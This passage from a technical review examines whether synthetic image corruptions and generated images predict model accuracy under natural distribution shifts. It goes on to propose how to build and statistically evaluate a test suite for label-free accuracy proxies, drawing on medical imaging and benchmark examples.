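Taori and colleagues then correlated effective robustness under each synthetic shift with effective robustness under seven natural ones, leaving out the ordinary models. The table shows the results for image corruptions. In the "worst nearby frame" rows, a model counts as wrong if it misclassifies any of up to 20 similar frames around the chosen frame.

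| Natural shift | All corruptions averaged | Best single corruption | Worst single corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.25 | 0.56 (brightness) | −0.06 (impulse noise) |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | 0.48 (brightness) | −0.14 (shot noise) |
| ImageNet-Vid, chosen frame | 0.60 | 0.67 (Gaussian blur) | −0.04 (fog) |
| YouTube video, chosen frame | 0.50 | 0.57 (Gaussian blur) | −0.07 (fog) |
| ImageNet-Vid, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | 0.80 (JPEG, spatter) | −0.64 (fog) |
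| YouTube video, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | 0.66 (spatter, speckle noise) | −0.60 (fog) |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.16 (brightness) | −0.15 (elastic distortion) |

No synthetic shift correlates highly with all the natural ones. The highest correlation, 0.84, is between the worst nearby frame in ImageNet-Vid and adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to make a model fail. Models trained to resist such attacks probably explain much of this correlation, as well as the −0.64 for fog, because they cope well with neighbouring frames but poorly with smooth changes such as lower contrast. Despite this advantage on video, ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary version, because they had lost so much accuracy overall.

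Even a good correlation can depend on how the corrupted images were produced. The brightness corruption correlates with ObjectNet at 0.48 in the public ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed, but at only 0.11 in Taori and colleagues' uncompressed version.

A correlation also does not mean that resisting the corruption makes a model robust to the natural shift. A model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy under that corruption, while an ordinary model lost 12. Under the natural shift to video, it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19.

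### Selecting corruptions by category

Taori and colleagues point out that a poor result for the average of many corruptions doesn't rule out a good one for a particular selection. Laugros and colleagues tried to find such a selection. Their method starts from the idea that two corruptions overlap if training a model on one also protects it against the other:

1. For corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, train three copies of a ResNet-18: one on clean images only, one with $c_1$ added and one with $c_2$ added.
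2. Divide each copy's accuracy under each corruption by its accuracy on clean images. Call the result $R$, with superscript 0 for the clean-trained copy and 1 or 2 for the others.
3. Compute the overlap:

$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{1}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}{R^{2}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{2}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}{R^{1}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

4. Repeat for every pair of the 40 candidate corruptions, so that each corruption has a list of 40 overlap scores.
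5. Group corruptions with similar lists, using the k-means clustering algorithm. Raise the number of groups until the lists within a group correlate at more than 0.5 on average, which happened at six.
6. Build a test set by choosing some of the groups and drawing the same number of corruptions at random from each.

For example, suppose a clean-trained model keeps 50% of its accuracy under motion blur. Training on motion blur raises that to 90%, and training on defocus blur raises it to 80%. Defocus training adds 30 points and motion-blur training adds 40, so the first fraction is 0.75. If the second fraction is 0.65, the two blurs have an overlap of 0.70.

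Five of the six groups have a clear visual meaning (spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions), and the sixth is a mixture. Laugros and colleagues generated 1,000 random selections of corruptions for each design and measured how much accuracy 21 models lost on each selection and on five natural datasets. The best design draws three corruptions from each of the six groups. The table shows the average correlation between the two losses for this design and for ImageNet-C.

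| Natural dataset | ImageNet-C | Three from each group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Mean | 0.702 | 0.748 |

The selection improves the mean by 0.046. All of the gain comes from artwork, sketches and a set of photographs chosen because a model misclassified them. The standard corruptions do better on ImageNet-V2, the closest of the five datasets to ordinary data collection, and Laugros and colleagues do not know why.

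The variety of corruptions matters more than their number. Six corruptions, one from each group, reach a mean of 0.716, which is higher than the mean for the 15 in ImageNet-C. Six corruptions from only two groups reach 0.668. Balance between groups also matters: with 12 corruptions from all six groups, the mean fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as the numbers drawn from each group became more unequal.

These correlations probably reflect overall accuracy in part. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, which they consider fair because their models have comparable accuracy on ordinary images. But the models range from a ResNet-18 to a large network pretrained on Instagram photographs, whose ImageNet accuracies Taori and colleagues measured at 69.8% and 84.2%. Laugros and colleagues also compared designs on the same five natural datasets they used to show the advantage over ImageNet-C,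 so they didn't test the chosen design on a new kind of natural shift.

### Corrupted, source and real shifted data compared

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger experiment in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, comparing corrupted data with ordinary source data. They fine-tuned ImageNet models of nine architectures on new tasks, producing more than 31,000 networks. They formed 172 pairs of source and naturally shifted target data from 36 datasets, including PACS, DomainNet, TerraInc and several from WILDS. They also applied 17 types of corruption, each at five severity levels, to the source test images.

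For each pair, they computed the rank correlation between error on corrupted source images and error on the target, then averaged the results so that every task counted equally. The average was 0.44. Error on the uncorrupted source images had a slightly higher correlation with target error, at 0.49.

They next tested whether corrupted images add information. For each pair, they fitted a line predicting target error from source error, then correlated the residuals with error on corrupted images. The average correlation was 0.01, so the standard corruptions added almost no information about robustness beyond what source accuracy already provided.

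Real shifted data did add information. The best predictor of a model's error on one target was its average error on other shifted datasets for the same task. For example, if a model is trained on photographs and used on sketches, the other datasets could contain paintings and cartoons. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that corruptions should not replace such data.

Their results for calibration are more favourable to corruptions and matter more for proxies. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy cannot exceed its expected calibration error, so a test that predicts calibration error also helps estimate how far off average confidence could be. Calibration error on source data was a poor guide to calibration error on the target. Calibration error on corrupted images was a clearly better guide, and other real shifted data was again the best. Corrupted images may therefore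 help identify models with trustworthy confidence, even if they don't help identify the most accurate ones.

### Synthetic and real bad weather

Corruptions might work better when they imitate the conditions in which people will use a model. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using models that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained the models on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, then compared the models' scores on 15 corruptions at severity 3 with their scores on ACDC, which contains real street photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

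The mean score over all corruptions correlated with the real score at 0.759, and Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that corruptions are a reliable substitute for comparing models. But the correlation does not adjust for accuracy on clean images, so it could arise because some models are better in all conditions.

Some individual corruptions also match their real counterparts better than others. Synthetic snow correlated with real snow at 0.867, but synthetic fog correlated with real fog at only 0.349. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Brightness correlated with night scenes at 0.270, which is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

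Corruptions that look more realistic are evidently not always better at predicting errors. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge artificial weather. The model accepted as realistic between 3% and 19% of the snow and rain images made by rule-based software, and 82% to 93% of those made by image generators. Rule-based software did best on fog. In Agnihotri and colleagues' experiment, however, snow was the most useful corruption, although it looked unlike real snow, and fog was one of the least useful.

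### Generated images as simulated shifts

Image generators can simulate changes that noise and blur cannot, such as a different scanner, patient or weather. *RadEdit* (2023) describes an early medical use, an edited test set of 2,774 chest X-rays without COVID-19 that carry the same incidental marks as X-rays from a collection of COVID-19 cases. A classifier that had learned to recognise the marks instead of the disease would misclassify these X-rays.

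More recent studies have compared results on generated images with results on real target data. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, a generator encodes a chest X-ray or mammogram, changes the recorded scanner or patient sex, and decodes the image with the anatomy largely unchanged. The study compares the change in classifier performance on these generated images with the change on real images from the other scanner or sex. The table gives the correlations between the two changes, alongside those for the best of five simple perturbations, such as blur and higher contrast. Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the results.

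| Change | Generated images, Pearson | Simple perturbation, Pearson | Generated images, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 |

The 0.93 for X-ray scanners comes from pooling nine classifiers moved to Philips scanners, where performance fell, with nine moved to scanners from another maker, where it rose. Suppose the generated images got the direction right for all 18 but ordered the classifiers at random within each group. Of the 153 pairs, the 81 with one classifier from each group would be in the right order and the other 72 would cancel out on average, giving a Kendall's tau of $81/153=0.53$, slightly higher than the measured 0.49. The result is good evidence that generated images can predict whether a new scanner will help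 or harm performance, but it gives little reason to use them to choose among classifiers that will all be used with the same scanner.

The generator also needed training images from the target scanner, though without disease labels. A hospital could use this method for a scanner that is already common elsewhere, but not for one that nobody has collected images from. The study also matched disease frequency between the real and source images, so it leaves out the change in frequency that a new hospital might bring.

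Killeen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling*, simulated a change of patients with a generator that produces full-body CT scans for a given sex, age, height and weight. They deliberately trained models to estimate body fat or muscle on patients in whom body size was misleadingly linked to body composition, so the models could use size as a shortcut. The models lost accuracy on generated scans of patients without that link, as they did on real scans of such patients.

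The generator varies only the characteristics it receives as input. When given the details of a man with an amputated leg, it produced a body with two legs because missing limbs were not among the inputs. A simulated population can therefore lack the unusual patients who cause problems for a model at a real hospital.

For everyday photographs, in *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated 14 changes of weather and style at adjustable strengths and tested more than 40 classifiers on them. The classifiers' ranking sometimes changed with the strength, so testing at a single strength can mislead. They compared the generated weather with real photographs using only one classifier, a ResNet-50, so the comparison cannot show whether models would rank the same on both. The ResNet-50's accuracy stayed higher on the generated images than on the real ones. Dünkel and colleagues suggest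 that the real photographs also differed in quality, size and noise. Those differences complicate a controlled comparison, but a deployed model would have to handle them too.

None of these studies computed a label-free proxy on both the generated images and the matching real ones, so it remains untested whether a proxy's error on a simulated scanner predicts its error on the real one.

### What a good selection can and cannot test

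Chosen corruptions work best for testing changes in the image itself. If a hospital knows that its new detector is noisier, it can add that amount of noise to labelled source X-rays and check whether the proxy falls along with accuracy. Trying one corruption from each of Laugros and colleagues' groups is also an easy way to screen out weak proxies. If a proxy can't follow accuracy when only the image quality changes, there is little reason to trust it when the patients change as well. A mediocre result is not enough to reject a proxy, though, since rotation prediction was among the worst methods on CIFAR-10-C and among the best on Office-Home.

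No selection of corruptions can test every kind of natural shift, because every corrupted copy keeps the original labels, class frequencies and patients. For example, a proxy that fails when pneumonia becomes more common can still pass every corruption test.

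## What a convincing evaluation suite would contain

A convincing test suite has to include the kinds of shift that synthetic corruptions leave out, with enough separate examples of each that a good result is unlikely to be luck. It also needs models that can't be ranked correctly by source accuracy alone, and test data that wasn't used to tune the proxy. Existing collections meet some of these requirements, but none meets all.

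### Kinds of change to cover

| Kind of change | Suitable examples | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Tissue slides from laboratories with different stains and scanners | Confident mistakes on images that look different but are still clear |
| Region | Satellite images or wildlife photographs from new places | Reliance on local backgrounds |
| Date | One hospital's X-rays, year by year | Slow changes that a proxy misses or exaggerates |
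| Class frequency | Seasons or clinics with more or less pneumonia | The assumption that classes stay as common as in the source |
| Subpopulation | Children, for a model trained on adults | Overconfidence on new groups |
| Broken cue | Sick patients without the scanner mark that usually accompanies the disease | High confidence based on a misleading cue |
| Corruption | One type from each of Laugros and colleagues' six groups | Inability to follow a simple loss of image quality |

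Each row needs several examples from different places. Ten scanners at one hospital share patients and radiologists, so they provide fewer than ten independent tests. Resampling one hospital's labelled X-rays to ten different pneumonia rates shows how a proxy's error changes with the rate, but all ten test sets still come from one hospital.

Removing a class altogether is a useful extreme case. *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* (Sun, Leng and colleagues, 2023) contains 180 test sets in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, 143 from web image searches and 37 from an image generator. When the researchers removed one or two classes at a time, confidence-based scores worked better without easily confused classes such as deer and horse. The nuclear norm was sensitive to removing classes in general.

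A suite should include some shifts that change only one thing, so that evaluators can find the cause of a failure. It should also include shifts that change the equipment, patients and disease rate together, as often happens when a model is moved to a new clinical site.

The suite should also include shifts that don't reduce accuracy. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes datasets that span years or decades, but only those on which models lost substantial accuracy over time. That selection suits its purpose of comparing training methods, but it is a drawback for testing proxies, because a proxy that always predicts a loss would look good.

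Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks on digits with a coloured pixel that revealed the label. A separate predictor used measurements from training to forecast when accuracy on images without the pixel would fall behind. With only the current measurements, it was right 61% to 63% of the time on a balanced test, but in training runs where the gap never appeared, it gave a false alarm at 75% to 82% of the points tested. Adding summaries of the previous 100 training steps cut false alarms to about 3%.

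Changes in labelling practice need to be tested separately, because they cannot affect a label-free proxy's estimate. Evaluators can ask two groups of annotators to label the same target images, then report the proxy's error against each set of labels.

The number of target images also matters. When Sun and colleagues reduced the test sets to as few as 100 images, every method's estimates got worse, especially on the team's own sets compared with corrupted ones. If a clinic plans to check 200 X-rays a month, the suite should use batches of about 200.

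### Models with equal source accuracy

Wenzel and colleagues plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for many pairs of datasets and found four patterns. The two accuracies rise together between clip art and sketches in DomainNet. From sketches to photographs in PACS, models with nearly the same source accuracy differ widely in target accuracy. On some other pairs every model does badly on the target, and some pairs show no clear relation. They found no pair where higher source accuracy systematically went with lower target accuracy.

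A proxy that only reproduces source accuracy would rank models well on the DomainNet pair but be useless on the PACS pair. A suite therefore needs groups of models whose source accuracies are within about one point of each other but whose target accuracies differ by more than measurement error. Evaluators can look for such groups by varying pretraining, augmentation and random seed. They should report the rank correlation within each group as well as over the whole pool.

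The pool should also mix architectures, especially when a proxy has fitted parts. Monin's predictor, fitted on convolutional networks, was right 74% of the time on new runs of the same kind. It was right 58% of the time when applied without refitting to a fully connected network, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Keeping tuning and testing apart

Before anyone calculates accuracy on the test shifts, evaluators should fix every part of the proxy, including its threshold, its exponent, any fitted line, and whether a high score means high or low accuracy. They should also fix the pass mark. Otherwise, they could see the results and then choose the version or pass mark that makes the proxy look best.

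The test shifts must also differ enough from the data used for fitting. Sun and colleagues estimated accuracy on each of their 180 sets with a line fitted to the other 179. But they made most of the sets by searching a few websites for the same objects in different colours. When the test set holds red objects from one website, the fitting data include objects in other colours from that website and red objects from the others. Holding out a whole website, or all the cartoons, would be a harder test.

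Monin avoided a more extreme version of this problem. The predictor used stretches of 100 training steps, and neighbouring stretches shared 99 of their 100 measurements. Dividing the stretches at random would have put almost identical data in both the fitting and test sets. Monin therefore assigned each whole training run to one set before cutting it into stretches.

How much to hold out depends on the intended use. A hospital group that has labelled data from nine of its sites and is opening a tenth can hold out one site at a time. A developer who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect should hold out an entire family of shifts, for example by fitting on corruptions, regions and dates and testing on new equipment.

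### Why the shift is the unit of evidence

Labelling more images from a hospital gives a better measurement of the proxy's error at that hospital. It doesn't show how the error varies between hospitals. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across hospitals, and evaluators label $m$ images at each of $S$ hospitals to measure a model with accuracy $a$. The standard error of the proxy's average error is approximately

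$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{a(1-a)}{m}\right)}$$

With $\sigma$ at 6 points, $a$ at 80% and 1,600 labels in total, the standard error is 3.2 points for four hospitals with 400 labels each and 1.8 points for sixteen hospitals with 100 each. Unlimited labels at the four hospitals would only reduce the 3.2 points to 3.0.

Theory on training models for new domains also treats the number of domains and the number of samples in each as separate requirements. The bound in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) guarantees generalisation only if both numbers grow without limit.

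The same reasoning applies to counting failures. Evaluators might define a failure as a rank correlation below 0.7, or as an error above 5 points. If a proxy fails on a share $p$ of all shifts, the chance that it passes on $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with $n$ passes, at 95% confidence, is therefore

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Clinical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a simple expression for confidence intervals in that case.

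After passes on six independent shifts, $p_{\max}$ is 39%, so the proxy may still fail on more than a third of such shifts. Bringing $p_{\max}$ below 10% takes 29 passes, and bringing it below 5% takes 59. If the proxy fails once, getting below 5% takes 93 shifts in total.

The result depends heavily on what evaluators count as independent. Suppose a proxy passes on all 95 test sets in CIFAR-10-C:

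| What counts as one shift | Shifts passed | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each corruption at each severity level | 95 | 3% |
| Each corruption type | 19 | 15% |
| Each of Laugros and colleagues' six groups | 6 | 39% |
| Each of the four original families | 4 | 53% |

The first row is far too optimistic because the five severity levels of one kind of blur are not independent. Large totals elsewhere can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings, but these come from six tasks, and the four medical tasks include only 28 real target conditions in total.

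A suite with ten independent shifts from each of the six natural families would have 60 shifts. If a proxy passed on all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 4.9% overall but 26% within any one family. The overall limit would apply only to users who encounter the six families equally often.

All these limits assume that the test shifts resemble those met in use, as a random sample would. If the choice of shifts is unrepresentative, passing more tests does not correct for it. Sixty hospitals in one country, for example, may be a poor guide to hospitals elsewhere. Public datasets also come from institutions that are able and willing to share data, and these may differ from the hospitals where a model is used.

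### What to report

Every rank correlation should come with a confidence interval that reflects the number of independent models. With 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.90 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.95. If the 30 models are six designs trained with five seeds each, and the seed makes little difference, the interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.99, nearly as wide as for the six chest X-ray models. Evaluators can account for this by resampling whole designs instead of single models.

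Evaluators should also report mean absolute error (MAE) and selection regret. If a proxy's raw score is not an accuracy estimate, they should state which data they used to convert it to one.

Accuracy alone is not enough when one class is rare. If 95% of patients are healthy, a model that labels every patient healthy is 95% accurate but finds no disease. Li and colleagues therefore use MOVAL to estimate measures such as sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model detects. A suite for medical proxies should also compare those estimates with the true values.

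The report also needs the worst result in each family, because averages can hide complete failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, demonstrated this on a related problem. They tested 24 measures meant to predict how much larger a network's error is on new data from the same source than on its training data. For each change to one training setting, such as the number of layers, they trained pairs of networks and counted how often a measure put them in the wrong order:

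$$\mathrm{SE}(C)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\operatorname{sgn}(G'-G)\,\operatorname{sgn}(C'-C)\big]$$

Here $G$ and $G'$ are the true gaps for the two networks, and $C$ and $C'$ are the measure's scores. The result is 0 if the measure is always right and 1 if it is always wrong. Some measures did well on average, but each of the 24 had at least one change for which it was wrong with every random seed.

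They also discarded comparisons in which the true difference was smaller than the noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different width. A proxy suite should likewise discard comparisons between models whose measured accuracies are too close to separate, since their order on a limited test set is partly due to chance.

A proxy tested on 50 hospitals will tend to have a larger worst-case error than one tested on five, because it is tested on more shifts. Reporting the number of shifts and the 90th percentile of the errors, as Dziugaite and colleagues did, makes the comparison fairer.

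Finally, evaluators should compare families of shifts over the same range of accuracies, since a wide range raises a correlation by itself. If the models score between 74% and 84% at a new hospital, evaluators can recalculate the correlation on corrupted images using only models whose accuracies fall within a ten-point band. If the correlation drops to the hospital's level, the hospital's narrow range can explain the original difference.

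### Three baselines

A proxy is worth using only if it does better than simpler methods. For ranking models, the obvious baseline is source accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues found that it was the best general predictor of target accuracy among the measures they could compute without other shifted datasets. Without this baseline, the correlation of 0.943 that Larrea and colleagues reported for their chest X-ray proxy would have looked more impressive than it was.

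Average confidence is the simplest baseline for estimating accuracy. It needs no fitting and no second model, and on some datasets more elaborate methods did no better.

The hardest baseline to beat may be a small labelled sample from the target. If experts label $n$ random images, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For a model with 80% accuracy, 100 labels give a standard error of 4 points and 400 labels give 2. If the errors are roughly normal, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so a proxy's MAE can be converted into the number of labels that would do equally well:

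| Proxy's MAE (points) | Equivalent number of random labels at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 255 |
| 3 | 113 |
| 5 | 41 |
| 10 | 10 |

In the *Agreement-on-the-Line* experiments, ATC had an MAE of about 12 points on Camelyon17. If a model's accuracy there were 75%, a pathologist could estimate it with the same average error by labelling about eight random patches.

The labelled sample also remains valid under any kind of shift, provided the labels follow the target hospital's own rule. Its likely error is known in advance and shrinks with more labels, whereas adding unlabelled images does not remove a proxy's systematic error. A proxy is still attractive where labels arrive late, or where a user needs estimates for hundreds of sites every week.

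Choosing between two models requires labels only for the images on which they disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 100 of 1,000 X-rays. On the other 900 they are both right or both wrong, so radiologists only have to label those 100 to find the exact difference in accuracy on this batch. As an estimate for future patients, this difference has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 3.2 points from labelling 100 randomly chosen X-rays.

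A small sample is less informative when the disease is rare. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, 100 random X-rays contain about five cases, too few to measure sensitivity. Collecting 100 cases would take about 2,000 random X-rays.

Users may also want to use the labels to estimate the new class frequencies and correct the model's predictions. *Modular Domain Adaptation* (2022), which deals with text, describes a way to use the same sample for both purposes. Half of the labels supply the class frequencies and the other half measure performance. The halves then swap roles, and averaging the two performance figures gives an unbiased result. With only 100 labels, the corrected models came within one percentage point of the accuracy they reached with the true frequencies.

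### A proxy that passes on corruptions and fails at a hospital

The published results for agreement show how such a suite would change a conclusion. Agreement passes Yu and colleagues' threshold of 0.7 on all four corrupted datasets, but its rank correlation is −0.64 on Camelyon17, where the target is a new hospital.

A paper that tested only corruptions could report four passes out of four. Even if the four tests were independent, the failure rate on similar corruptions could be as high as 53%. The tests are not fully independent, because they share the same corruption software and their images come from only a few photograph collections.

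The hospital result shows that agreement can fail badly at a new site, but one hospital is too few to estimate how often it does. At 95% confidence, one failure in one attempt only rules out a failure rate below 5%. Suppose evaluators added five more hospitals and agreement failed at one of them. With two failures in six, the failure rate at hospitals could be anywhere from 6% to 73%, with 95% confidence in each limit separately. That range is still very wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that agreement fails at fewer than one hospital in twenty.

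The evidence still supports the claim that agreement ranked models of mixed architecture well on photographs with standard corruptions. Agreement's good results on satellite images and new batches of cells are encouraging, but each comes from a single dataset, so they do not support a general claim about new regions or laboratories.

A claim limited to certain conditions might be more useful. The method's developers could propose that users rely on agreement only when the agreement rates lie close to a line, which was not the case on Camelyon17. Evaluators would then count failures only among the shifts that meet this condition, and report how often shifts don't meet it. They would need data from new hospitals, because the developers would have chosen the condition after seeing the Camelyon17 result.

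### How existing collections compare

The table compares the design with ODP-Bench, CIFAR-10-Warehouse, Wild-Time and *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). The WILDS column covers the six datasets that ODP-Bench uses.

| Part of the design | WILDS | ODP-Bench | CIFAR-10-Warehouse | Wild-Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and site | One target hospital, new laboratory batches | Same | None | None |
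| Region | Satellite images, wildlife cameras | Same, plus four more camera sites | None | None |
| Date | Satellite images, mixed with region | Same, plus video frames | None | Five datasets |
| Class frequency | No controlled changes | No controlled changes | Moderate imbalance, all classes present | No controlled changes |
| Subpopulation | Online comments | Same, plus faces and chest X-rays | None | Only as populations change over time |
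| Broken cue | None by design | Three single-class sets | Odd colours and settings | None by design |
| Corruption | None | Four datasets | 188 sets for comparison | None |
| Models | 90 per image dataset, from ODP-Bench | 1,444, with few architectures on some datasets | 73 classifiers | One architecture per dataset |
| Tests of proxies | None | Rank correlation for ten proxies | MAE and rank correlation, one set held out at a time | None |

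ODP-Bench covers the most kinds of change, but often with only one or two examples of each. Yu and colleagues attribute the shift in eight of its 29 datasets to data collection. Those eight include both images from a new hospital and repeated collections of everyday photographs, which are much easier for most proxies. A proxy's average over the group would therefore be weak evidence of how well it works at a new hospital.

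CIFAR-10-Warehouse has by far the most test sets. With a ResNet44, the average MAE across methods was 3.62 points on corrupted images and 6.65 on its own sets, with the largest errors on cartoons (9.14). Its sets also separate the methods better. Averaged over 40 classifiers, nine of the ten methods had errors between 3.3 and 4.1 points on corrupted images, but between 4.5 and 7.1 on the new sets. However, the 180 sets vary mainly in colour, style and website. Sun and colleagues also removed unsuitable images by hand, which may have made the sets cleaner than the images a deployed model would receive.

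Wild-Time is the only one of the four that focuses on shifts over time. Two of its five datasets contain images: American school portraits from 1930 to 2013 and satellite images from 2002 to 2017. Yao and colleagues report performance in the worst period as well as the average. Their streaming test evaluates a model trained up to one date on the next few periods, which is similar to how a hospital would use it. But neighbouring years resemble each other, so 40 years of portraits provide fewer than 40 independent shifts.

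Some existing datasets could supply more shifts than researchers now take from them. As Sun and colleagues note, iWildCam contains photographs from 323 cameras, but researchers usually merge the cameras into a few groups because no single camera records every species. A proxy suite could keep the cameras separate, since a model used at a new camera will normally encounter only some of the species. Even after dropping cameras that took too few photographs or stood too close together, enough might remain to reach 59.

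It is harder to add targets in this way with chest X-rays. The four collections that Larrea and colleagues used give 12 ordered pairs of source and target, but only four targets. The training data for the public medical models in their study included three of the four, so only PadChest is new to those models.

### Two objections

No suite can certify a proxy for every shift, since Garg and colleagues proved that every method depends on some assumption about the shift. But users rarely need such a guarantee. A hospital needs to know whether a proxy works for changes like the one it faces, and a suite can provide evidence of this if its claims stay within the tested families. For example, "Failed at none of 30 new hospitals that used the same labelling rule" is a useful claim, and readers can see where it stops applying.

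The hospital must then judge whether its own change belongs to a tested family. It can use its records to compare scanner models, patient ages and past disease rates, but it has to ask its radiologists or label a sample to find out whether they use the same labelling rule.

The other objection, that labelled natural shifts are expensive, is true, and it is the main reason researchers rely on corruptions. But a suite needs many shifts more than it needs many labels for each one. At 100 labels per site, 59 hospitals would require 5,900 labelled X-rays, far fewer than the 88,018 in PadChest. Organising access to the hospitals would probably cost more than the labelling. With 100 labels, the standard error at each site would be about 4 points, small enough to detect large failures but too large to confirm that an estimate is right to within a point or two.

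Hospitals can also run a small labelled audit when they start using a model. Suppose a proxy estimates 80% accuracy, and the hospital labels 100 random X-rays and investigates if the model gets fewer than 72 right. If the estimate is correct, this raises a false alarm about 2% of the time. If true accuracy is 65%, the audit detects the problem about 91% of the time, but at 70% it does so only about 63% of the time. A hospital that needs to detect a ten-point error reliably would therefore need to label more X-rays.

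*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) supports labelled audits for a related task, in which a model gives a set of possible classes instead of one answer. Without limits on the shift, source labels and unlabelled target images do not determine how well these sets work for each class, but a labelled audit does. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels.

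Audits also spread the work of building the suite over time, since each one adds a real shift with known labels. If hospitals publish their results whether or not the proxy worked, the evidence grows with every new site. Publishing only the successes would make the failure rate look too low.
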